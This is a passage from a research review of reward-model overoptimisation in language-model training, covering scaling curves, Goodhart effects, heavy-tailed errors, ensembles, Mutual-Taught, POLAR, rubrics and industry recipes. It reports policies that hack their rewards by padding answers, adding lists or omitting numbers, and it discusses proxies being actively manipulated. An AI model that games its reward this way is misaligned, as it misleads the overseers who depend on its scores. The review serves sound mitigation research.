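At the same divergence, policies trained with the penalty scored higher on the proxy reward than policies trained without it, but no higher on the gold reward. A developer watching only the proxy would think the penalty had improved the policy.

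The penalty is still useful, because stopping near the peak is much better than going past it, and a penalty may be easier to manage than choosing when to end the run. However, the developer has to find a suitable strength without seeing the gold reward. The team also cautions that the result could depend heavily on their training settings. PPO's own limit on each update seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty did, for reasons they could not explain.

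### Why the gold reward stops rising

Gao and colleagues explain their curves using four kinds of Goodhart effect, which Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished in 2018.

Regressional Goodhart is selection on noise. Suppose the proxy score is the gold reward X plus independent noise Z. An answer with a very high proxy score is probably a good answer, but it has probably also been lucky. If X and Z are both normally distributed, the expected gold reward of an answer with proxy score s is

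E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If the noise has half the variance of the gold reward, the ratio is 1/1.5, or two thirds. An answer that scores 3 points above the mean is then 2 points better on average, and one that scores 6 above is 4 points better.

Under these assumptions, noise alone can't make the gold reward fall, because the variance ratio is always positive and the expected gold reward therefore rises with the proxy score. Even if the noise had nine times the variance of the gold reward, the expected gold reward would rise by a tenth of each gain in proxy score. The same relationship holds approximately for non-normal noise that stays within a narrow range. Since the gold reward did fall in the experiments, either the noise broke these assumptions or something else caused the fall.

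Gao and colleagues' main explanation is extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation takes the policy outside the range of answers where the proxy is reliable. For instance, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy would learn to reward length. Optimisation would then produce answers much longer than any in the data, and at some point the extra length would stop helping. They think this accounts for most of β, and that regressional Goodhart accounts for the difference between the proxy's steady rise and α. Larger proxies had a smaller β, which would mean they remain reliable further from their training data.

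In causal Goodhart, a feature correlates with quality but does not cause it. If well-informed writers tend to write more, length will predict quality, but making an answer longer won't make it better informed. The gold reward then falls short of the proxy, much as it does with noise.

Adversarial Goodhart occurs when the policy actively manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that the curves might not hold for stronger ones.

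The experiment did not separate the four effects. It measured two constants per curve, and linking them to particular effects is an interpretation.

### Rare but enormous errors

The variance formula assumes that very large errors are extremely rare. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that if errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence and almost no improvement in its answers. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t.

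For example, suppose the chance that an answer's error exceeds t is 1/t³ for any t above 1. The policy writes its usual answers most of the time but occasionally writes one with an enormous error.

| Size of the errors it seeks out | How often it writes such an answer | Gain in average proxy reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 0.5% of the time | 7.5 | 0.07 nats |
| Above 1,000,000 | 0.0005% of the time | 7.5 | 0.00014 nats |

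With normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 1, the same gain from error alone would take at least 28 nats. The KL penalty for such a gain is large when the errors have a light tail and almost zero when the tail is heavy. Nearly all of this policy's answers are ones it would have written anyway, so their quality hardly changes.

The proof shows that such policies exist, but reinforcement learning might never find one, because an answer that appears once in a billion samples is unlikely to come up in training. Kwa and colleagues also think it more likely that proxy reward and divergence would both grow during training, which could still improve the answers. A bounded reward would rule the problem out.

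Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose replacing the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which gives much more weight to large increases in an answer's probability. One version takes the logarithm of the average of π/π₀ over the trained policy's answers, whereas KL averages the logarithms. In the example above, this version gives about 10 nats for the first policy and 17 for the second, so favouring rarer errors brings a larger penalty. They prove that limiting this kind of divergence also limits the gain in proxy reward for a family of heavy tails somewhat lighter than the one in the example.

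Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have heavy-tailed errors by examining the scores of two open models, since a light-tailed score suggests a light-tailed error. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were close to a normal distribution. The other model, based on Pythia 1.4B, also looked light-tailed when it scored random tokens. The team also searched for token sequences that Starling scored very highly. A policy that wrote the highest-scoring sequence they found 1% of the time would diverge from its starting model by 13.35 nats, and its average score would rise by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of all possible sequences, so it could have missed worse ones.

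### Errors that depend on quality

Kwa and colleagues also proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty improves the answers without limit. The open reward models they tested looked light-tailed, yet the gold reward fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors are not independent of quality, although OpenAI's reward models might also have had heavier tails than the open ones.

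In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) worked out how each kind of error affects best-of-N when quality has an upper limit.

| Error in the proxy score | Average quality as N grows |
|---|---|
| Normal, with the same spread for every answer | Keeps rising towards the maximum |
| Laplace, whose tails shrink exponentially | Rises to a plateau below the maximum |
| Heavy-tailed | Eventually returns to the starting average |
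| Normal, but with a wider spread for poor answers | Can end up below the starting average |

In the last case, the reward model's errors vary more for poor answers than for good ones. They need not have heavy tails or favour poor answers on average. Suppose half of a policy's answers are good and worth 1, and half are poor and worth 0. The errors average zero for both groups, but their standard deviation is 1 for good answers and 2 for poor ones. This might happen if the reward model was trained on many good answers but few of the strange ways an answer can go wrong.

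| Answers considered | Share that are good |
|---|---|
| All | 50% |
| Score above 0.5 | 63% |
| Score above 3 | 25% |
| Score above 6 | 0.02% |

Mild selection for high scores helps. But a good answer needs an error of 5 standard deviations to score above 6, while a poor one needs only 3, so nearly all the highest scores belong to poor answers. About one answer in 1,500 scores above 6, so a best-of-N search can find one.

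Ranking accuracy would hardly reveal the problem. This reward model ranks a good answer above a poor one 67% of the time. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations, the selected answers got worse even though the proxy ranked 83% of pairs correctly. With N = 64, about half of the selected answers come from the top 1% of scores, so errors confined to that 1% can make the selected answers worse while barely changing the average accuracy over all pairs.

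With heavy-tailed errors, a closer correlation between proxy and true reward delays the decline in quality but does not prevent it. Gui and colleagues simulated best-of-N up to N = 512 at six levels of correlation. For the heavier tails, quality had clearly begun to fall at all six levels. For the lightest of the heavy tails, it was still rising, although in theory it must eventually fall there too.

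### How much improvement the data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons help but could not express the effect of data as a simple law. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a budget of K nats of KL divergence, the largest possible gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

Moving further from the starting policy can bring more improvement while K is less than log M. Once K exceeds log M, the data limit improvement and provide no reliable signal for further optimisation.

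Their model treats the possible answers as a large pool, with gold rewards drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each answer is suitable for a given prompt with probability p. If p = 1, all prompts share the same answers, so a comparison made for one prompt is useful for every other prompt. If p is small, most comparisons give no information about a new prompt. The starting policy chooses answers independently of their rewards, so its average gold reward is μ.

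The upper bound comes from two separate arguments.

*The divergence limit.* A standard inequality states that changing a policy by K nats can raise the average of any quantity f to at most K plus the logarithm of the starting average of exp(f). Let f be t(R − μ), where R is the gold reward of the chosen answer and t is any positive number. For a normal distribution, the starting average of exp(f) is at most exp(t²σ²/2), so

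t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2.

Dividing by t and choosing the value that makes the right-hand side smallest, t = √(2K)/σ, gives

gain ≤ σ√(2K).

*The data limit.* M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The labels contain no information about any other answer, so its expected reward is still μ. Even a policy that used the data perfectly could do no better than pick the best of those 2pM answers. The expected maximum of many normal variables grows as the square root of the logarithm of their number, which leads to

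gain ≤ σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

Both limits apply, so the gain can't exceed the smaller one. Noise in the labels doesn't affect this argument. Aouad and colleagues also proved that a policy can come within a factor of about √2 of this upper bound when M and K are large. Annotators compare every pair among √(2M) answers to produce a ranking, and the policy chooses from that ranking.

Extra data raise the limit only slowly because the bound depends on the logarithm of M, the number of comparisons. If prompts share all their answers and a developer goes from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000, log M rises from 9.2 to 11.5, and its square root rises by about 12%. The exact expression in the bound gives an 11% increase. Extra data help more when prompts have little in common. With p = 0.001, the same increase in comparisons raises the limit by about 32%.

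The law also suggests that the divergence budget, K, should grow in step with log M. Ten times as many comparisons would then justify about 2.3 more nats, which for best-of-N means a tenfold increase in N. But developers can't use the law to calculate a safe value of K, because nobody knows p for a real dataset and a trained reward model uses its data less well than the ideal one in the theory.

The theory also does not explain why the gold reward falls. Its proxy is the best possible estimate of the gold reward given the comparisons, and optimising such a proxy harder past the data limit brings no benefit but does no harm. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) studied a similar model in which a proxy contains only limited information about the true reward. They proved that a sufficiently capable agent that maximises such a proxy causes a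 catastrophe, as they formally define it. But however little information is available, optimising some proxy weakly enough improves on the starting policy.

### Testing the law

Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters, made by NVIDIA from Llama 3.3. Their proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They took 1,000 prompts from Arena and made 300 comparisons for each, up to 300,000 in total. They then sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 other prompts. They found the value of N that gave the highest gold reward and recorded how this peak changed as the proxy was trained on more data.

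They fitted a straight line to the peaks as a function of √(log M) and of three alternatives. R² is the share of the variation that each line explains. With the smallest proxy and best-of-N, the results were:

| Gain grows in proportion to | R² |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 99.2% |
| log M | 99.0% |
| √M | 80.3% |
| M | 57.1% |

The proposed law had an R² between 97% and 99% for all three proxy sizes. When the team added noise that changed a third of the labels, R² was about 95% to 96% for the two smaller proxies. The results were similar when the team reweighted the sampled answers by exp(score/β), where β is the KL coefficient, to imitate the ideal policy from KL-penalised training.

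The experiment shows convincingly that returns to data diminish quickly, but the evidence for the square root is weaker. For the smallest proxy, log M fits as well as the square root, and slightly better when the labels are noisy. The two larger proxies favoured the square root when the labels had no noise. Each line also had two free constants, so the fits test the shape of the curve, not the size of the gain that the theory predicts. The team increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so some of the benefit may come from a wider range of prompts. A developer who collected more comparisons on the same prompts might get a different curve.

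No policy was trained in these tests. Aouad and colleagues leave that, along with human preferences, to future work.

### When a model stands in for people

The main limitation of both scaling studies is that their gold standard is another reward model. In the riddle at the start of this section, the gold model gave 0.55 to the pothole and only 0.48 to the sponge, which most people would call the right answer. If the proxy and gold models make the same mistake, a policy that exploits it will raise both scores, and the curve will look better than one based on human ratings. Gao and colleagues note that reward models may be substantially correlated. Their experiment also leaves out errors by human annotators, who sometimes choose an answer that only appears to be what they want.

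The same rise and fall occurs in other set-ups. In one run in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the proxy reward measured how well a policy's medical answers met lists of written criteria. The gold score, from a different and harder set of medical questions, peaked at 31.2% around step 240. It then declined while the proxy climbed to 72%, and it was below its peak at step 600. In a similar run on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), training with DPO, which has no separate reward model, also makes answers worse at high KL divergence, sometimes before the first pass through the data is complete.

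Best-of-N has held up better in tests where correctness can be checked. Gui and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each question in two sets of mathematics problems and selected among them with each of four reward models. When the reward models saw both question and answer, accuracy never showed a statistically clear decline as N increased. When the question was hidden, accuracy clearly declined for one of them, the Allen Institute's Tulu reward model. Its best result came at N = 4, compared with N = 64 when it could see the question, and by N = 256 its accuracy had dropped by 6 percentage points. Across 65 further combinations of task and reward model, failures were rare and all involved writing code.

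Those 65 combinations had only 32 answers per prompt, which corresponds to about 2.5 nats, and 256 answers would reach only 4.5. Gao and colleagues followed their best-of-N curves to 10 nats, and reinforcement learning can go much further. A curve that is still rising at N = 256 is therefore weak evidence of what a long training run against the same reward model would do.

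## Which changes to the reward model or the training loop delay the damage?

A KL penalty or an early stop limits how far the policy moves, but neither makes the reward model more accurate. Developers can try to correct the reward model's errors by combining several reward models, collecting new labels as the policy changes, or giving the reward model extra information, such as a reference answer or a list of criteria.

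### Combining several reward models

If several reward models make different mistakes, an answer that exploits one of them will usually get an ordinary score from the others. A set of reward models used together is called an ensemble. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the members' scores:

- take the mean
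- take the minimum
- take the mean and subtract λ times the variance between the members, where λ sets the size of the penalty.

The table shows how these rules treat three answers. The scores are invented, and λ is 0.5.

| Answer | True quality | Scores from five members | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1 | 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Poor, but fools one member | 0 | 6.0, 0.1, −0.1, 0.2, −0.2 | 1.2 | −0.2 | −1.69 |
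| Poor, but fools all five | 0 | 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.2, 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |

The mean ranks the second answer above the sound one because one member greatly overrates it. The minimum and the variance penalty both correct this. No rule helps with the third answer, because all five members make the same mistake and their close agreement looks like confidence.

Coste and colleagues tested the rules with Gao and colleagues' method, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They trained each ensemble's five members on the same labels with different random seeds. In some experiments they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators.

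Best-of-N sampling with a reward model ensemble showed no overoptimisation up to N = 12,500 when it used the ensemble's minimum score or a variance penalty. Using the mean score did lead to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy. Compared with a typical single reward model, ensembles raised the final gold reward by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones.

Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced it but did not prevent it. Adding a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, prevented it while hardly limiting the policy's improvement. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably limited improvement.

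Disagreement between ensemble members helps explain these results. With noisy labels, the variance between members grew by about 2.5 times when the policy was trained on the mean, but by only about 20% with the variance penalty. The policy trained on the mean was apparently producing answers that only some members overrated.

### When every member makes the same mistake

Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, so the flips did not favour any particular kind of answer. Human labels can contain consistent biases, which every member of an ensemble may learn. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained ensembles on human preferences and reached a less optimistic conclusion.

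They also studied the effect of pretraining, using five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes. Copies of the same size differed only in the random seed used for pretraining, which also determined the text each copy saw. They then fine-tuned every copy five times for each task. A "pretrain ensemble" combines reward models from different pretraining runs, while a "finetune ensemble" combines reward models from the same run.

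The reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs. The largest ones averaged 71.4% on summaries of Reddit posts, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed on the best of 16 answers more than half the time. The answer one reward model ranked highest tended to score well with others from the same run but much lower with those from other runs. Reward models from the same pretraining run therefore have many errors in common.

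This difference affected the selected answers. A larger reward model rated summaries chosen by best-of-N above summaries from the starting policy 85.3% of the time when a single reward model did the selecting, 87.3% with a finetune ensemble and 90% with a pretrain ensemble. Pretrain ensembles also led to the least overoptimisation in reinforcement learning.

Even pretrain ensembles did not prevent reward hacking. About 8% of the answers in the helpfulness data used a list, with little difference between chosen and rejected answers. After reinforcement learning against a pretrain ensemble, about half of the policy's answers used one. Summaries became twice as long when the reward measured general quality. When it measured factual consistency, they became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a summary that claims less has fewer chances to be wrong.

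Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles detect uncertainty near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

They also had to deal with the arbitrary offset in each reward model's scores. If one model in the ensemble scores every answer to a prompt 5 points lower than the others, it will nearly always supply the minimum, and the rest of the ensemble has no effect. To prevent this, they added a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each preference pair towards zero.

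### How many independent votes an ensemble has

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a standard formula to show how much a shared error limits an ensemble. Suppose each of J members has errors with variance σ², and any two members' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is then

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/J].

Adding members shrinks the second term but not the first. With ρ = 0.56, four members reduce the variance only as much as 1.5 independent members would, and an unlimited number would reduce it only as much as 1.8.

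Afrin and Shihab found about this much overlap among four real models, which together were worth roughly 1.5 independent ones. The true number may be higher than 1.5, because they measured errors against another learned judge, and any random error by that judge looks like an error that all four models share.

They also proved that nobody can detect a shared error from the members' scores alone. If every member overrates lists by 2 points, the scores are the same as if lists really made answers 2 points better. Telling these cases apart requires outside evidence, such as human labels or a program that checks answers.

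In a test with checkable answers, a small language model wrote 32 solutions to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Selecting solutions by the mean score of five judges gave a correct one 2.8 percentage points more often than using a typical single judge (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8). Using the minimum score or applying an uncertainty penalty was not reliably better than using the mean. Only about 3% of the solutions were correct, so the test had little power to detect differences between these methods.

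Eisenstein and colleagues also found that taking the mean of the ensemble's scores usually worked about as well as any other rule for combining them. Their best-of-N tests stopped at N = 64, whereas Coste and colleagues went up to 12,500. A larger sample is more likely to include an answer that one member scores far too highly, so cautious rules may matter only when optimisation is strong.

### Cheaper ensembles

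Scoring an answer with five reward models takes about five times the memory and computation of using one. *UMM-RM* (2025), a study of reward models built from several experts, describes ensembles whose members share most of a network. The members can differ only in their last layer, or each can have its own small set of added weights, a technique called LoRA. According to the paper's summary of earlier work, LoRA ensembles resist reward hacking better than those that differ only in the last layer.

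In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) instead fine-tune several reward models and average their weights. The result is a single network, so scoring an answer takes no more compute than usual. A policy trained with the averaged model won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with a single reward model.

*WARM* averages the weights of reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. Their weights stay close enough that the averaged model also works well, whereas averaging unrelated networks usually produces a useless one. The shared starting point rules out combining models from different pretraining runs, which helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. Averaging also leaves only one network, so a penalty can't be based on disagreement between models.

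Ensembles were still the most common way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty in 2026, according to *RewardUQ* (2026). *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) proposes a single reward model that outputs a distribution, as Siththaranjan and colleagues' models do, so that developers can optimise a pessimistic summary of it. One such summary is the lowest average reward that an adversary could produce by shifting the distribution, if each nat of KL divergence costs the adversary τ. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, this gives

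μ − s²/(2τ),

which has the same form as Coste and colleagues' variance penalty. It can still fail if the distribution is narrow and wrong. A spread learned from preference labels may reflect how much annotators disagree about familiar answers, and need not widen when the policy writes something strange.

### New labels for the current policy's answers

Human labels on the current policy's answers can correct an error that every reward model in an ensemble shares. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) explain in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that a changing policy forces the reward model to extrapolate beyond its training data. When this leads the reward model to overrate certain answers, training makes those answers more common, so developers who sample from the policy will find many of them to label.

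If the reward model scores a padded answer 3 points above a concise one, it predicts that people will choose the padded answer 95% of the time. When an annotator chooses the concise one instead, the Bradley–Terry loss narrows the gap with a gradient of size 0.95, close to the maximum of 1. A label that confirmed the prediction would produce a gradient of only 0.05. A few hundred labels that contradict the model's preference for padding may therefore do more to correct the error than many thousands of old pairs in which no answer was padded.

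Christiano and colleagues, and later Bai and colleagues, retrained their reward models on new human labels as their policies improved. The main drawback is the amount of annotation required. At the pace of the Skywork-Reward-V2 annotators, a similar team would need about a month to produce 10,000 new labels. Developers would have to repeat this whenever the policy had changed enough to exploit new errors in the reward model.

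New labels also can't correct the annotators' own mistakes. If people prefer confident wrong answers, collecting more of their labels will strengthen the reward model's bias towards those answers. AI judges are cheaper, but Pan and colleagues note that they tend to favour their own writing and can be influenced by the order of the answers.

### Updating both models without new human labels

Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, tried to keep the reward model up to date without further human labels. Their method alternates between the two models:

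1. The policy writes several answers to each prompt, and the reward model ranks them.
2. The policy trains on these rankings with DPO.
3. The old and new versions of the policy answer another set of prompts. The new version's answer becomes the chosen one and the old version's answer the rejected one.
4. The reward model trains on these pairs, mixed with pairs from the first round of policy training.

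The labels in the third step are based on the assumption that training has improved the policy. To make this more likely, the team saved several versions of the policy during training and kept the one that most often beat the previous policy according to the reward model. They stopped if its win rate was below 60%. They also discarded pairs in which the reward model scored the new answer much lower than the old one.

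Shi and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and an existing reward model of the same size. They compared their method with repeated DPO using a fixed reward model. GPT-4 judged the policies on the benchmarks Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, which adjusts for length.

| Policy | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 23.1% | 20.6% |
| Three rounds of DPO, same reward model throughout | 47.2% | 34.7% |
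| Mutual-Taught, first round | 38.4% | 33.9% |
| Mutual-Taught, second round | 54.1% | 38.4% |

Mutual-Taught used only two thirds of the prompts to train the policy, so its advantage over repeated DPO did not come from more policy data. Part of its Arena-Hard gain may come from longer answers, because the average length grew from 549 to 682 in the second round and the win rate is not adjusted for length. Mutual-Taught also lowered accuracy on GSM8K mathematics problems from 75.2% to 70.7%, though repeated DPO lowered it slightly more.

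The reward model's score on RewardBench rose from 84.7 to 87.0, almost entirely because of better results on reasoning. The team also used the updated reward model to train a different policy, Mistral-7B-Instruct, which won 46.8% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 42.0% when trained with the original reward model.

### Can the loop reinforce its own errors?

The loop can reinforce the reward model's errors because no step requires outside evidence that the new answers are better. Suppose the reward model overrates confident wording, and the policy has become more confident without becoming more accurate. The loop labels the confident answers as better, which trains the reward model to overrate confidence even more.

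The safeguards would probably miss this. The reward model selects which version of the policy to keep, so it will tend to choose one that exploits its errors. The filter removes a pair only if the reward model scores the old answer clearly higher, but the reward model would give the confident new answer a high score. Shi and colleagues also prove that each round improves the result, but they assume that the automatic labels are unbiased.

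In a longer test, they divided the prompts for policy training into four parts and ran four rounds.

| Round | Win rate over the previous policy, according to the reward model | AlpacaEval 2, judged by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.5% | 34.7% |
| 2 | 67.3% | 41.0% |
| 3 | 65.1% | 44.9% |
| 4 | 57.7% | 40.3% |

In the fourth round, the reward model still rated the new policy above the old one, while GPT-4's rating fell by 4.6 points. This is the usual pattern of overoptimisation. The 60% threshold would have stopped training in time, but the team chose it with the first round's win rate in mind and tested it on only one sequence of this length. Another policy might exploit the reward model more successfully and keep a high win rate while its answers got worse.

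Shi and colleagues acknowledge that training without a limit could lead to overoptimisation. They ran a second full cycle, in which they used the improved models only to generate data and trained new models from the original ones. Both the policy and the reward model improved again. Restarting from the original models prevents errors in the weights from accumulating directly, but the generated data can still carry those errors into the next cycle.

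### POLAR: scoring an answer against a reference

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, change what the reward model learns before it sees any human preferences. Their method, POLAR, first trains it to recognise whether two answers come from the same language model. Each training example contains two answers from model A, called A₁ and A₂, and one from model B, called B₁, all to the same prompt. The loss is

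−log σ(r(A₁, A₂) − r(A₁, B₁)).

This is the Bradley–Terry loss again, but r now takes a reference answer as well as the answer to score. The reward model learns that A₂ is a closer match to A₁ than B₁ is. The developers already know which model wrote each answer, so they need no annotators and can generate as many examples as their budget allows.

The second stage teaches the reward model which differences matter to people. A single policy generates three answers, and annotators rank them. The best answer becomes the reference, and the reward model learns to score the second-best above the worst. Because all three answers come from the same policy, recognising which policy produced an answer no longer helps the reward model score it.

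During reinforcement learning, the reward model compares each new answer with a reference answer to the same prompt. Dou and colleagues used PPO to train four policies with each of several reward models, then averaged the results over 20 benchmarks. The strongest competitor was WorldPM, a 72-billion-parameter reward model.

| Policy | Before PPO | WorldPM, 72B | POLAR, 1.8B | POLAR, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
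| InternLM3-8B | 56.5 | 60.5 | 62.6 | 63.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.4 | 49.6 | 52.7 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.0 | 58.8 | 60.4 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.5 | 67.2 | 68.6 | 70.5 |

The comparison with WorldPM favours POLAR because only POLAR had the reference answers. Dou and colleagues therefore measured the effects of the references and the new pretraining separately, using InternLM3-8B as the policy. A 7-billion-parameter reward model with neither raised the average to 59.7. Adding references raised it to 60.8, and adding the pretraining as well raised it to 63.2, so most of the gain over the ordinary reward model came from the pretraining.

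Fine-tuning InternLM3-8B to imitate the references gave 56.4, no better than before. The policy therefore benefited from having its own answers scored against the references, not just from training on good examples.

POLAR depends on the quality of its references. If a reference contains an error, an answer that repeats the error may score higher than one that corrects it. Open-ended prompts may have many good answers that look nothing like the reference. Pretraining also trains the reward model to detect each language model's style, so a policy might gain reward by copying the references' style without matching their substance.

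The main results for POLAR compare benchmark scores after training and do not plot proxy and gold reward as optimisation continues. They show that POLAR can train better policies, but not that it delays overoptimisation.

### Rubrics and written judgements

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer. For a question about chest pain, the rubric might give 5 points for telling the person to seek urgent care, 3 for not recommending a specific drug and 2 for asking how long the pain has lasted. A language model checks the answer against each criterion, and an answer that meets the first two gets a reward of 8 out of 10. A longer answer gets a higher reward only if it meets another criterion.

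Scoring answers against a list of criteria makes the reward easier to inspect, but the policy can still exploit what the list leaves out. It could earn every point while making a false claim that no criterion covers. It could also give each criterion only a cursory sentence, because the judge may accept a brief mention where a doctor would want a proper explanation.

The medical run in *Rubric Dropout* showed that rubrics do not prevent overoptimisation. A single run like this can't show whether a rubric resists optimisation for longer than an ordinary reward model would.

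Policies can also hack generative reward models, even though developers can read the reasons these models generate. One of Lai and colleagues' policies collapsed while its reward kept rising.

A policy may also exploit written judgements in different ways. It could learn to imitate the judge's style, since AI judges tend to favour their own writing. A judge's preference for an answer's position is easier to control. When Eisenstein and colleagues used a language model to evaluate their policies, they showed it each pair in both orders, sampled eight judgements per order and took the majority. This removes most of the position effect but needs 16 judgements per comparison, which would take a lot of compute over a reinforcement learning run.

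### What each remedy needs

| Remedy | Extra requirements | Who or what judged the results |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble with one pretrained model | Several fine-tuned reward models | A gold reward model |
| Ensemble with different pretrained models | Several pretraining runs | A larger reward model and a language model |
| New human labels | Annotators for every round | People supply the new labels |
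| Mutual-Taught | More generation and training | GPT-4 |
| POLAR | A reference for each prompt, and large-scale pretraining | 20 benchmarks |
| Rubrics | Written criteria and a judge to check them | In *Rubric Dropout*, a harder set of questions |

How much we can trust these results depends partly on the judge. Eisenstein and colleagues saw more reward hacking when the judge was a general language model than when it was a reward model trained on the same preferences as the ensemble, probably because that reward model shared some of the ensemble's errors. No people judged the final policies in Coste's and Eisenstein's teams' tests of ensembles, or in the tests of Mutual-Taught and POLAR.

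If a developer already has a pretrained model, using a small ensemble of reward models with a weak KL penalty takes relatively little compute and reduces errors that differ between members. Correcting errors that all members share requires outside evidence. For qualities that no program can check, this evidence is usually human labels on the policy's latest answers.

Developers can combine the two by asking people to label only the answers on which the ensemble disagrees. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which choosing answers to label this way worked no better than choosing them at random. An error that every member shares produces no disagreement, so developers also need to label some answers that the whole ensemble scores highly.

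## How are reward models used in current training, and what has gone wrong in a released product?

Developers of current language models train in several stages, each with its own kind of reward, whereas experiments on overoptimisation usually train one policy against one reward model. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon trained an open model in eight stages. The model first learned to imitate good answers. It then learned reasoning, coding, instruction following, and three kinds of work with tools, such as searching the web, through reinforcement learning. Programs supplied the reward in some of these stages and AI judges in others. Only the eighth stage used a preference reward model.

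A preference reward model guides the first of five reinforcement learning stages in NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade. Neither recipe uses direct preference optimisation (DPO). Chang and colleagues wanted the reward model to score the policy's own answers, which a fixed set of preference pairs does not allow. Pan and colleagues identify the same weakness in DPO, but note that it is stable and needs little compute.

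The line between verifiable and learned rewards is not always clear. In Nemotron-Cascade's last stage, the policy learns to repair bugs in real software. Running every repair to test it would have limited the amount of training data, so Wang and colleagues asked another language model whether the policy's repair matched the human one. For most repairs, they used the probability of "yes" as the reward.

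Two training recipes can't show what most developers do. Chang and colleagues complain that published accounts of this kind of training often leave out details another team would need. Their own account and NVIDIA's are useful because they include failed attempts and results from each stage.

### Amazon puts RLHF last

Chang and colleagues ordered their training stages partly by how easily a policy could exploit the reward. They considered the preference reward the riskiest, so they ran that stage last to limit how long the policy trained on it. They included the stage because the policy's answers had grown longer without becoming much more useful, and because no earlier stage had checked the final answer for harmful or incoherent content.

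The team used Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, one of the reward models trained on the 26 million curated pairs. This stage needed only prompts, and the team collected no new human labels. To compare three possible sources of prompts, the team first scored the answers already in each dataset.

| Source of prompts | Usable pairs | Average score, chosen | Average score, rejected | Average length, chosen | Average length, rejected |
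|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena votes | 53,502 | 17.06 | 12.08 | 1,055 tokens | 624 tokens |
| HelpSteer3 | 29,506 | 9.60 | 2.95 | 439 tokens | 373 tokens |
| HH-RLHF | 75,815 | −4.23 | −8.41 | 79 tokens | 73 tokens |

The scores don't show which dataset is best, because a reward model's zero point can differ from prompt to prompt. The team learned more from trial runs. With HelpSteer3 prompts, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. The reward model also couldn't reliably judge responses to prompts that had complex constraints or required tools.

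The team chose prompts from HH-RLHF. Using all of them had harmed coding and instruction following, so the team removed every pair with a missing, empty or otherwise broken answer, about a third of the total. The policy never sees those answers in training, so the filter presumably helps by also removing broken conversations. The team used only the prompts, so it did not matter that HH-RLHF's labels are a poor basis for a general reward model.

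NVIDIA's experience suggests that HelpSteer3 prompts can be suitable for RLHF. Wang and colleagues also took their RLHF prompts from HelpSteer3, but their reward model had been trained on those prompts and was nine times as large. A prompt's suitability seems to depend on whether the reward model being used can judge the answers to it.

### The length penalty and the final checkpoint

The Amazon team subtracted a penalty from the scores of overlong answers because answers were already too long and a higher score from the reward model did not always mean a better answer. When Wang and colleagues trained without such a correction, a policy trained with their 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise its score by writing more, while one trained with their 72-billion-parameter reward model kept its answers at a much steadier length. Amazon's reward model has 8 billion parameters, close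 to the smaller of these.

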